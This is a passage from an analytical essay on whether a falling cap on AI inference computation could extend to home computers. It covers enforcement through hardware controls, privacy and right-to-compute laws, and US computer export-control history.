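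Someone preparing written material in advance can also wait. If a cap halved the speed of their machine, they could start earlier or let it run overnight. But a car has to recognise a pedestrian immediately, and a person who asks a chatbot a question doesn't want to wait an hour. Voice fraud does have to run in real time, but so does every legitimate voice assistant, and the two do nearly the same arithmetic.

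A cap on rated speed would separate dangerous use from ordinary use even less well. To rule out a machine that can do 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, the upper figure for disinformation, the cap would have to fall to about a sixtieth of the speed assumed earlier for a phone.

### Small models and old chips

Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could carry out these campaigns effectively. His evidence is uneven. In one experiment, models with as few as 7 billion weights were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones. But for fraudulent e-mails, he relies on a test of Claude 3.5, a closed model from Anthropic, and argues that several small open-weight models have since overtaken it on Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' preferences, which is weak evidence of whether they could deceive anyone.

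This uncertainty matters for how much damage small models can do today, but it makes little difference to the cap. Suppose disinformation required a huge model that used a trillion weights for every token. At eight tokens a second, it would need about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, roughly the V100's rating in 32-bit arithmetic, the measure Puri uses. Lack of memory, rather than the cap, would prevent a home computer from running such a model.

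The result is stronger because the reference chips are old. Puri's ten V100s have a combined 32-bit rating of about 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, less than half the 16-bit speed of one RTX 4090. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers a hardware limit of 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which sounds strict by current standards. That limit would allow someone to own five H100s or sixteen older A100s, and it is more than thirty times the combined rating of the ten V100s.

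A falling cap would eventually reach that level, but by then the campaigns would need less computation too. A cap that starts at 10^20 FLOP/s is 200 million times the upper figure for disinformation, and if both fall threefold a year, that ratio would be the same ten years later. The cap would keep blocking the abilities it blocked at the start, which never included these campaigns. To block them, a regulator would have to lower the cap faster than efficiency improves, which would restrict more and more legitimate uses.

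### The shrinking signature of capable AI

In *Beyond Training* (2026), Samar Ansari of the University of Chester makes a more general argument against identifying dangerous AI by its computation. Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI while it runs. Some depend on recognising highly capable inference by the amount and pattern of computation it uses. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, so a rule tuned to today's level will let the same ability through later. Ansari therefore considers these methods usable for present AI systems but not durable.

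A falling cap is meant to solve this problem, but it works only if dangerous inference keeps using more computation than ordinary inference. Ansari expects the difference to narrow, partly because models that use a small share of their weights for each token put less load on the links between chips, making the most advanced systems look like routine ones. For single conversations, there is already no difference, because a model like DeepSeek's needs about the same speed to write an answer on any subject.

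*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about training. As algorithms and chips improve, inspectors have to monitor more hardware to detect training that produces the same ability, unless they monitor a great deal from the start. The paper adds that AI may automate algorithm research relatively early, which would make the detectable signature of training shrink faster.

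The rate is uncertain for another reason. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level. But after adjusting for hardware, it finds that better algorithms account for a gain close to that seen in training. The rest comes from cheaper hardware, pricing, and developers training models for longer or on a larger model's output so that the models need less computation to run.

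The paper cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more computation for training can cut the computation needed for inference about tenfold. A regulator who considered only better algorithms would therefore lower the cap too slowly. Aguirre's training cap would limit how far developers could do this, but a developer whose model took 10^25 FLOP to train could still use a hundred times more before reaching 10^27.

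### A cap on speed and numbers

Someone who favours an inference cap could accept all of this and reply that the cap isn't meant to stop fraud. Aguirre proposes his cap to prevent runaway superintelligence, and leaves other harms mainly to liability, licensing and safety standards. A rule against very fast or very numerous autonomous systems can still work even if a single small model can write a dishonest e-mail.

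This purpose is older than Aguirre's proposal. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) suggested limiting an AI system's hardware to avoid "speed superintelligence", a mind that thinks like a person but much faster. It cited an estimate that the human brain performs at most 10^17 operations per second. That figure corresponds only loosely to one human mind, because an operator with 10^17 FLOP/s could now run about 60,000 copies of DeepSeek's model, each writing faster than a person.

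The earlier example gives the reply some support. In it, 10,000 agents working on one project used 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 40,000 times the upper figure for the disinformation campaign. A cap between the two would stop the agents without affecting a person at home. But it would also stop a chatbot service with 10,000 unrelated customers, unless the law counted by causal chain.

Puri agrees that limits on computation can reduce harm that grows with scale, such as harm from drone swarms and mass surveillance. But he objects that scale is often a poor guide to damage. The disinformation campaign he modelled was small, yet people think it influenced a major political event, and someone who used AI to design a deadly pathogen might need very little computation. The pathogen example is the more serious problem for a cap, because it is much harder to establish whether the disinformation campaign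 changed anything. Puri's study measures the campaign's computation but not its effect.

### When a group of agents fits on one machine

The reply holds only while dangerous groups of agents need more speed than an everyday machine has. The earlier formula for the cap can estimate how long that will be. Suppose each agent needs 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, as in the earlier example, and a top gaming card starts at 10^15 FLOP/s and improves at the rate assumed before. That time then depends on how many agents it takes to be dangerous, which nobody knows.

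| Agents needed to be dangerous | Speed needed today (FLOP/s) | Years until one card is fast enough, g = 3 | Years until one card is fast enough, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 10^20 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 500,000 | 10^18 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^16 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 10^15 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, a new card runs at between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s when it becomes fast enough. The reply fails for gaming cards at roughly this speed, because a cap low enough to stop the agents would also make the card illegal. If 50 million agents are needed, a cap starting at 10^20 FLOP/s could work for years without affecting home computers. If 10,000 are enough, that starting cap is already 5,000 times too high, and a low enough cap would reach gaming cards in one to two years.

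The table assumes that a card can use its full rated speed, but memory limits currently prevent this. An RTX 5090 running Qwen3.6 27B has room for two or three agents at once, not hundreds, under Epoch AI's allowance for the memory that intermediate results need. The table's dates are therefore probably too early for a single card. Better ways of storing intermediate results would make the actual dates earlier.

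However, the agents could be spread across many machines. A thousand home computers running ten agents each, connected over the internet, could do the work of a cluster. Ansari warns that many small deployments could together use as much computation as one large one without any of them crossing a threshold.

### When one copy is enough

The reply fails much sooner if a single copy of a model is dangerous. Barnett points out that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, roughly the memory of thirty gaming cards. He thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster too small for governments to monitor, and that stopping people from using it after its release might be impossible. For such a model, a cap based on the number of agents would be too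 high from the start. Barnett concludes that preventing its training would cost far less than controlling its use.

In favour of a cap, he also mentions that if a model is dangerous only when it does a great deal of computation for each task, people may be able to misuse it only on large clusters that governments already monitor. Small machines can make up for some of this by running longer, so a cap might do little against someone willing to wait. But it could still help against systems that are dangerous because they act faster than people can respond.

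Barnett is especially concerned about models that can automate AI research, since they could improve algorithms quickly just by running. Such models might fit on a small machine but need large ones for their experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* projects that, if past trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will come from developers with about 10^18 FLOP/s of hardware, or roughly a thousand H100s. Rules on large clusters might then slow automated research even after the models themselves could run on a desktop computer. Half of the innovations would still need less hardware than that. Any that made models cheaper to run would make every date in the table earlier.

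## What would it take to enforce a cap on everyday computers?

To enforce a cap on everyday computers, a government would need a legal definition that covers them, controls in new machines, a policy for machines people already own, and a way to know what those machines run. The difficulty depends mainly on what the cap measures. If it limits a chip's rated speed, the government can enforce it at the factory without monitoring anyone, but new computers have to get slower every year, whatever their owners use them for. If it limits only the computation used for AI, games and video editing can run at full speed, but the government needs a way to distinguish AI from other programs on a vast number of private machines. No existing technology seems able to do that reliably when the owner tries to evade it.

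### A definition that covers gaming cards

Defining which chips a cap covers is probably the easiest part, because US export rules already reached a gaming card in 2023. In October of that year, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, tightened its limits on AI chips sold to China and some other countries. The agency scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. It exempts lower-scoring chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, but it controls any chip that scores 4,800 or more, including one made for games. The RTX 4090 does about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, so it scores about 5,280. In a filing to investors that month, NVIDIA listed both the RTX 4090 and the H100 among the products that would need export licences.

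NVIDIA then made a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with about 11% fewer processing cores and a score just under 4,800. It had to redesign the card only once because an export threshold stays the same until the agency changes it, but a falling cap would require a new redesign every year.

The export rule was also easier to apply than a domestic cap would be. It covered companies that ship chips abroad, not Americans who already had an RTX 4090. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls alone do not let a government check who uses a chip after its sale, or for what.

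Some people who want strict controls on AI expect them to cover desktop machines. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an illustrative text from If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, and its drafters say they are not policymakers. It would largely leave a technical body to decide what counts as an AI chip. One drafter expects powerful desktop GPUs sold for AI work to count, because they are often within a factor of three of data-centre chips on most measures. The comparison is plausible, since even the RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a third of the H100's 16-bit speed. The same drafter thinks a ban on the best consumer cards would be acceptable in return for a treaty, but that a ban on consumer laptops would be very costly or impossible.

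A falling cap on rated speed would reach new gaming cards in 2035 and laptops less than two years later, on the earlier assumptions with g = 3. By 2038 no new card could exceed about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a third of the speed assumed for a top card today. By 2040 the limit would be close to the speed assumed for a phone today.

A government could enforce this with ordinary product rules. It would test samples, fine manufacturers and block imports that exceed the limit, much as it does with polluting cars. It would not have to monitor owners. But the limit would also restrict everyone who edits video, runs engineering simulations or plays games, even though the AI it is meant to limit uses only a small part of the machine's speed when writing an answer.

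### Machines that people already own

New gaming cards would exceed the cap first, but older ones would soon follow. If cards improve 1.3-fold a year, a new card is 3.7 times as fast as a five-year-old one. The older card would exceed the cap 1.2 years after the new one if the cap falls threefold a year, or seven months after if it falls tenfold a year. At the threefold rate (g = 3), even ten-year-old cards would exceed the cap within about two and a half years.

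Letting people keep these machines would be the cheapest policy, but it would exempt a large stock of hardware that gets more useful for AI as algorithms improve. The cards would probably also rise in value, because nobody could legally buy anything as fast. Buying them back at $2,000 each would cost $2 billion per million cards, and some owners would refuse to sell. A ban on possession would be hard to enforce without searching homes.

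It could also require owners to install a software update that adds the controls. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre says that many of his requirements could be added to existing hardware through software and firmware updates, although robust solutions would need changes to later generations of chips. (Firmware is the low-level software a device runs when it starts.) He is writing about specialised AI hardware, whose operators depend on the manufacturer and have a lot to lose from breaking the law. The owner of a gaming card, however, can decline the update, or disconnect the computer from the internet and keep using it.

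So the controls would have to be in the machines before the cap reached them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop controls built into chips, and that it would take another four years for enough of those chips to be in use. The total is 5.5 to 8 years, while a cap starting at 10^20 FLOP/s would reach a gaming card in 4.5 to 8.5 years. The estimate is for AI chips, and people may well keep home computers for longer than data centres keep their chips.

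Suppose a government wanted every card up to five years old to have the controls on the day the cap reached new cards. With g = 3, manufacturers would have to start including the controls in 2030. Development would have to begin by late 2028 if it took 18 months, and should have begun in spring 2026 if it took four years. With g = 10, cards with the controls should have been on sale since early 2026.

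### The controls that phones and chips already have

Most modern phones, and some laptops, contain a secure component that the rest of the device cannot read. According to Aguirre, this component ensures that the phone installs only approved operating-system software, keeps fingerprints and other biometric data on the device, and makes a lost or stolen phone useless to anyone except its owner. Similar features on an AI chip rely on a cryptographic key unique to each chip. The chip can sign messages with this key without revealing it, and anyone who receives a signed message can check which chip sent it.

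Aguirre wants AI chips to use this technique to take instructions from a "governor". By default this would be the company that sells the chips, but several parties could share the role. For example, three out of five might have to agree before a chip was allowed to run. He lists five functions such chips could perform. The table lists them with the closest ratings from Ansari, who grades twenty mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". "Near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without basic research. "Requires R&D" means it looks technically possible but has no working prototype.

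| Function | What the chip does | Readiness | Network connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Answers timed messages from known servers | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware | Needed for every check |
| Approved connections | Exchanges data at high speed only with listed chips | Speculative | Needed only to change the list |
| Metered use | Stops or slows down when its licensed computation runs out | Requires R&D | Needed for renewals, unless the owner can load a code by hand |
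| Speed limit | Runs a model no faster than a set rate | Not rated separately | Not needed if the factory fixes the limit |
| Attested training | Signs proof of the code, data and computation used | Requires R&D | Needed to deliver the proof |

Location checks are the closest to ready. No signal travels faster than light, so if a chip replies to a server's message within ten milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. The H100 already has a secure component that could sign the replies.

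A location check does little to enforce a cap, however, because it reveals where a chip is but not what it runs. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, presents this as an advantage because the software could confirm a chip's approximate position but could not disable the chip or expose its work. Barnett wants a stricter version for the next generation of AI chips, which would have to prove their location to function. A laptop with the same requirement would stop working, or lose the use of its graphics chip, whenever it was offline for too long.

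Allowing only approved connections would hardly affect a home computer, because it can run a model by itself. The restriction is meant to stop people from assembling large clusters for training, but it may not prevent this. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights using machines on different continents, linked at ordinary internet speeds.

Metered use comes closest to what a cap requires. The H100 already has counters that track the FLOP it performs, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and someone with access to the firmware could probably tamper with them. Ansari describes a stronger design that scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which disables an essential circuit when its allowance runs out. Each block needs up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use up to about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100, or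 2% of those in a phone chip with 20 billion. Nobody has made a chip with these blocks, and Ansari suspects that they would have to be larger to withstand attack.

A meter also limits total computation more naturally than speed. If the cap is 10^13 FLOP/s and a phone capable of 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s receives a day's allowance each morning, it could run at three times the legal speed for eight hours and then stop. To enforce the cap on speed, the chip would have to measure its speed from moment to moment.

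Slowing a chip down also doesn't necessarily stop it from running AI. In one licensing scheme that Ansari mentions, a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. A gaming card rated at 10^15 FLOP/s would then run at 10^13, which is too slow for most new games. But if the reduction applied only to arithmetic, the card would still calculate six times as fast as a DeepSeek model needs to write its replies in a conversation.

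Attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running, may be easier on a home computer than in a data centre. The H100 can already check that its firmware is genuine and report the result, but the available version doesn't support work spread over several chips, so it can't be used for large training runs. This limit would matter less on a home computer, which usually has only one graphics chip. Ansari also mentions that a security design from Arm, whose technology is in most phones, could help monitor inference on small devices, though probably not in data centres.

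Such components have a mixed record. Aguirre considers them well established and generally quite secure in phones. Ansari is more cautious, because researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's best-known version and keep finding flaws in the kind used in small devices. The H100's protections are meant for cloud computing and don't defend the chip against someone with physical access to it, which every home computer owner has to their own machine.

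Ansari argues that the controls need not be perfect, because cheating will usually cost more than complying if it requires laboratory work on every chip. That is reasonable for physical attacks, but a software flaw is different because one person can find it and everyone else can download a way to exploit it.

### Telling AI apart from other programs

NVIDIA has already tried to make gaming cards worse at one particular task. Miners of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, had been buying the cards in bulk, and NVIDIA wanted to keep them for gamers and sell miners a separate product. In February 2021 it announced that the software driver for a new card, the RTX 3060, would recognise the calculation used to mine Ethereum and cut the card's mining speed by about half. It later added the limiter to other new models but not to cards already sold. The limiter slowed miners for a time, but they found ways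 to recover some of the lost speed and eventually all of it.

The limiter shows that a manufacturer can target one kind of program without spying on anyone, because the check ran on the owner's machine. But Ethereum mining was unusually easy to target because all miners ran the same fixed calculation. There are thousands of AI models, and anyone can alter them. Inference also consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is ordinary work for a graphics card. NVIDIA's gaming cards run a neural network to sharpen the picture in games, so a limiter that slowed every neural network would make many games worse. One that exempted approved networks would give people a reason to disguise other models as approved ones.

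Data centres have better tools for recognising AI, but these don't transfer well to homes. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use, network traffic and chip activity, but nobody has systematically tested it on people who are trying to fool it. Even if it were equally accurate for inference at home, it would misjudge five million out of 100 million computers. Electricity use alone is an even cruder signal, because a game and a chatbot can both keep a graphics card busy. Most monitoring that is ready today relies on cloud companies' billing records and customer checks, which don't cover machines that people run themselves.

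Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, argued in *Lockdown* (2012) that there is no good way to stop a general-purpose computer from running particular programs. A general-purpose computer can run any program that somebody can write for it. In the copyright dispute he was writing about, film and music companies wanted computers that would run everything except programs for copying their work, but Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build such a computer. Engineers can instead build a complete computer and add software that watches what the owner does and intervenes when it detects something forbidden. The owner has every reason to remove that software, so it has to hide from them and override their instructions. Doctorow called the result a computer with spyware on it, and expected many other industries to ask for the same thing once their products depended on computers.

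An iPhone can block apps without reporting its owner to the authorities, but it does so by refusing every app Apple hasn't approved, which is different from blocking one kind of program and running all others. The block is also incomplete, because a phone's web browser runs code from any site the user visits, and that code can include a small AI model. To close the gap, Apple would have to restrict the browser as well. On a desktop computer, where people can install any operating system and write their own programs, allowing only approved software would remove most of what makes the machine general-purpose.

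Doctorow's argument therefore works well against a cap on AI use but not against a cap on rated speed. A speed cap doesn't block any program, so the computer doesn't have to monitor which programs it runs. A government that wanted to avoid spyware could cap speed instead, but that would make every machine slower.

### Why containing a model is harder than preventing it

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to be able to halt AI development, but he is pessimistic about enforcement on small machines. His plan focuses on training. Governments would ban training runs above a set size, move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let people keep using existing models, which he doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous.

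If somebody trains a dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch inference too, either by detecting forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or by checking that chips run only approved models. They would also have to supervise every cluster that could run the model, however small, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody could prove that it was gone. Developers keep many copies of a model during training, on different chips and from different stages. Someone could also have extracted the weights from supposedly secure hardware by measuring its power use or other physical behaviour, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. A government that began surveillance as soon as it learned of the model might still be too late. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem,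 and he considers both developing and releasing such a model almost impossible to reverse.

Once the weights are public, enforcers would have to watch everyone with suitable hardware, not just AI companies. A cap on everyday computers would matter most then, but it would also be hardest to enforce.

Barnett would prefer governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and promote cloud access, so that people can use the chips without possessing them. This is far less intrusive than inspecting home computers, and it might work for data-centre chips. But if it extended to gaming cards, people would have to rent much of the computing power they now own, and the rental company could see what they did with it. Barnett also concedes that governance based on computation would probably become infeasible if algorithms improved so much that one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically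 dangerous model.

### Privacy and the right to compute

Many people run models at home so that nobody can watch. *AI Goes Off the Grid* mentions researchers who used local models to remove patients' names from radiology reports, and lawyers who worry that a cloud service's records could expose what clients tell them or make them lose legal privilege. It also mentions activists, who can use a local model to plan political action without a company or a state logging every prompt. A monitor that read prompts would take away this privacy. One that reported only a FLOP count would reveal much less, but it couldn't distinguish a radiology report from a fraudulent e-mail.

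Aguirre expects privacy objections even to his original plan, which covers only large clusters. He admits that for a single country the plan looks "a lot like a nationalization of computation", because the government would have so much control over how people use computing power. He replies that only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate, but that argument no longer works if the cap reaches people's own computers.

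Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) defends Plan A, a proposal under which the United States and China would each know where all the AI chips are, so that neither had to trust the other. Critics had compared the proposal to a global panopticon. Alexander's defence is good as long as the chips are in data centres, since a register of industrial equipment is far less intrusive than a camera in every home. But Plan A also considers what might follow if the production of consumer hardware roughly doubled. It suggests tradable quotas for consumer chips, a redesign that would make the chips unsuitable for training AI, or both. Such a redesign would run into the same difficulty as the mining limiter.

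Some US politicians want to protect private computing by law. Montana passed the first "right to compute" act, which its governor signed on 17 April 2025, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025), a reprinted press release. The main provision, in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), applies when the government restricts people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes and so infringes their rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

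This test is demanding, but it still allows regulation. The preamble of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* notes that industry leaders see a high risk to public health and safety in some uses of powerful computers. A state could argue for a cap on the grounds that preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest. It would have more trouble showing that a limit on rated speed was narrowly tailored, because the limit would apply equally to people who never run AI. A limit on AI use would be narrower, but enforcing it would require monitoring.

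New Hampshire considered going further with a constitutional amendment saying that individuals' right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed", but the state's House rejected it in a voice vote in January 2026, according to LegiList's *CACR 6* (2026). An ordinary bill, the New Hampshire General Court's *Right to Compute Act* (2026), based the right on privacy as well as property and free expression. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, a campaign statement, argued that citizens shouldn't have to petition officials to establish that a technology is lawful, and said that New Hampshire would be the second state to pass such a law. The bill reached the state Senate, but Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) recorded in June that it had not become law and was in interim study, where legislators may examine it further.

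As of late 2026, Montana's is the only enacted law of this kind in these records. It would be a weak obstacle to a national cap, because a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law and a later Montana legislature could repeal the act. Such laws matter more as a sign of the opposition a cap on home computers would meet, since Montana acted when no government had proposed to enforce one.

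### The case for accepting intrusive monitoring

The most serious argument on the other side comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if anyone could build a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. In a large population, a few people would want to cause mass destruction, whatever happened to them. Punishing them afterwards would be useless, and no society could survive for long unless it stopped nearly all of them in advance.

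Bostrom's hypothesis is that some future technology will put civilisation in a position like this unless governments become much better at preventing crimes and at acting together. The harm would have to be at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts longer than a decade. As an extreme remedy, he imagines everybody wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI screens the recordings for signs of a forbidden activity. He argues that if the danger were great enough, the loss of privacy could be the lesser evil, though he acknowledges that such a system could help a despot and doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true.

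Someone who accepts this can agree with Doctorow about spyware and still want it on every computer. The two would disagree largely about the size of the threat. The fraud and disinformation campaigns that Puri modelled fall far below Bostrom's threshold. A model that let any competent user make a pandemic virus might meet it, and Barnett takes the possibility of catastrophically dangerous models seriously.

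Bostrom's argument doesn't lead to a cap in FLOP/s, though. If one copy of a model on one machine is enough to cause a catastrophe, it may need no more speed than a harmless chatbot. Monitors would have to find out which model each computer was running and what its owner asked it to do, and they would have to miss almost nobody. If ten million people had suitable machines and the system missed one in a thousand, 10,000 people would remain unwatched, and in Bostrom's scenario any one of them could cause a catastrophe.

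A government might also act too late. If it found Bostrom persuasive only in an emergency, it might wait to act until a dangerous ability appeared in a frontier model. In Epoch AI's comparisons, models that fit on a gaming card trailed the frontier by six to twelve months, while the controls that Ansari assesses would take at least five and a half years to develop and spread. To be ready in time, the government would have to require monitoring hardware in ordinary computers years before anyone could demonstrate the danger meant to justify it.

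## What would be lost if the cap stopped above everyday machines?

If a government stopped lowering the cap at an exemption floor, people could keep using their own computers freely, but the cap would gradually stop restraining the abilities it was meant to limit. Better algorithms would allow AI to do more under the same cap each year, and some users could get around it by pooling exempt machines. The cap would still limit how far one operator's system could outgrow everyone else's, which would help against very large groups of AI agents but do little about harm that one home computer can do.

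### How fast the limit loosens

When the cap stops falling, it still blocks the abilities it blocked at the start, but its effective limit then begins to rise. If the computation needed for the same work falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a system running at the fixed cap can do work that would have needed g^t times as much computation when the cap stopped falling. After five years, that is 243 times as much if g = 3 and 100,000 times as much if g = 10.

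A fixed floor might not exempt everyday machines for long either. Suppose a government promised today never to lower the cap below 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the speed assumed earlier for a top gaming card. With g = 3, a cap starting at 10^20 would fall to that level in 8.4 years. New top gaming cards would then run at about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and their successors would exceed the cap within five months. To keep them exempt, the government would have to raise the floor as cards got faster, which would loosen the limit further.

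| Years after the cap stops | Fixed floor, g = 3 | Fixed floor, g = 10 | Floor rising 1.3-fold a year, g = 3 | Floor rising 1.3-fold a year, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 3.9 | 13 |
| 3 | 27 | 1,000 | 59 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 243 | 100,000 | 900 | 370,000 |

These multiples measure computation, and a system that can do 243 times as much work is not 243 times as capable. Its owner could run 243 copies of the old system, let one copy reason for longer, or use a larger model if the machine has enough memory, but each option brings diminishing returns. In Suvarna and colleagues' tests, giving a small model 32 attempts instead of one nearly doubled the share of tasks it solved.

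A modest improvement can still matter a great deal, because practical abilities may appear abruptly even though the technical scores they depend on improve continuously (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). A fixed cap would also loosen faster for some abilities than for others. Gundlach and colleagues' prices imply gains of 1.2-fold to 22-fold a year, depending on the ability. Over five years, the cap would loosen by a factor of 2.5 at the lowest rate and about five million at the highest, though the highest rate would probably not last that long.

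### Export limits that followed the market

US export controls on high-performance computers are the closest precedent for a rising floor. From the early 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a set speed to many countries, while slower machines were exempt or faced lighter rules. The government wanted to keep potential adversaries from using fast computers for purposes such as designing weapons. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete, because mainstream computers were improving too.

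The Commerce Department measured computer speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces how the limits changed. From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The later rows of the table apply to the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

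| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers |

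The limit for civilian buyers in these countries rose 27-fold in six years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Even so, at the speed assumed earlier, a phone today does about 150 times as many operations per second as the highest limit in the table, though on shorter numbers.

Two tests shaped these decisions. The first was whether the government could keep track of machines of a given speed at an acceptable cost (controllability). *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, concluded that the government could not effectively control the export of some computers. The second test was whether buyers could get similar machines from another country (foreign availability).

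Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) later reviewed the study. Their report, *Export Controls* (1998), lists the six factors the Stanford researchers used to judge how controllable a computer is: its power, how easily its owner can upgrade it, its size, the number sold, whether the maker sells it directly or through resellers, and the price of the cheapest version. The researchers reasoned that a model becomes uncontrollable after two years on open sale, because owners begin to replace it and the maker may lose track of the old machines. They judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS had already reached that point, and that 7,000-MTOPS machines would by 1997.

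GAO found no empirical evidence behind these conclusions. The researchers had not estimated what control would cost, and their estimates of how many sales would make tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. Officials could not explain why they had set the 1996 limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when the researchers had described much faster machines as uncontrollable.

The auditors found that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to China or Russia from foreign suppliers without restrictions, because subsidiaries of US companies dominated sales abroad and Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar controls. Even so, 17 American computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and paid an $8.5 million fine.

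Gaming cards would be very hard to control, judging by the Stanford factors. They are small and easy to install, and shops sell them in far larger numbers than the few thousand that worried the researchers. This is a good practical argument for a floor, but it doesn't show whether the exempt machines are harmless.

### How ordinary computers overtook the limits

By 2000, officials were setting limits according to what manufacturers expected to sell. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how they chose that August's limit of 28,000 MTOPS. The fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and a 6,100 MTOPS model was due in the autumn. Manufacturers expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so officials set the limit about 8% above that. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) cited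 continuing technological advancement in the computer industry as the reason.

The 2002 increase followed the same pattern. The new limit was 190,000 MTOPS, the speed that McLoughlin and Fergusson report a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would reach. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the faster ones exceeded the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China.

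Each increase also exempted computers with some military uses. A 1998 law required the president to report on foreign availability, all militarily significant uses of the newly exempt machines, and the effect of those uses on national security. The president's 2000 report covered 22 military uses, although an earlier study had found 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines between the old and new limits for civilian buyers. The justification for the 2002 increase focused on availability, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

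Officials eventually changed the measure as well as the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do for multimedia. This overstated those processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. MTOPS also did not distinguish ordinary processors from specialised vector machines, which mattered more for national security.

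The new measure counted only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplied the speed of vector machines by 0.9 and of others by 0.3, to reflect how well each performed in practice. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, so a machine with ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s and a vector machine at about 8 × 10^11. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it set this limit in recognition that China already had clusters of ordinary computers among the world's 500 fastest systems.

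The change made sense for its purpose, but the same formula would be useless for an inference cap because it ignores the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic that AI chips mostly do. Even after the change, the government raised the limit again in 2016, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, a trade newsletter from Visual Compliance.

US officials raised the export limits to follow the market, while an inference cap has to fall to keep blocking the same abilities. The export controls could still be useful as they rose, because they protected an American lead in computing and did not have to block any particular use forever. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a story that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958 MTOPS supercomputer, about a quarter as powerful as the mass-market Pentium processors sold some years later. By then, officials had given up on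 controlling that much computing power and were trying to restrict faster machines. A government that lets its floor rise similarly gives up control of more computing power with each increase, and the loss grows as algorithms improve.

### Pooling exempt machines

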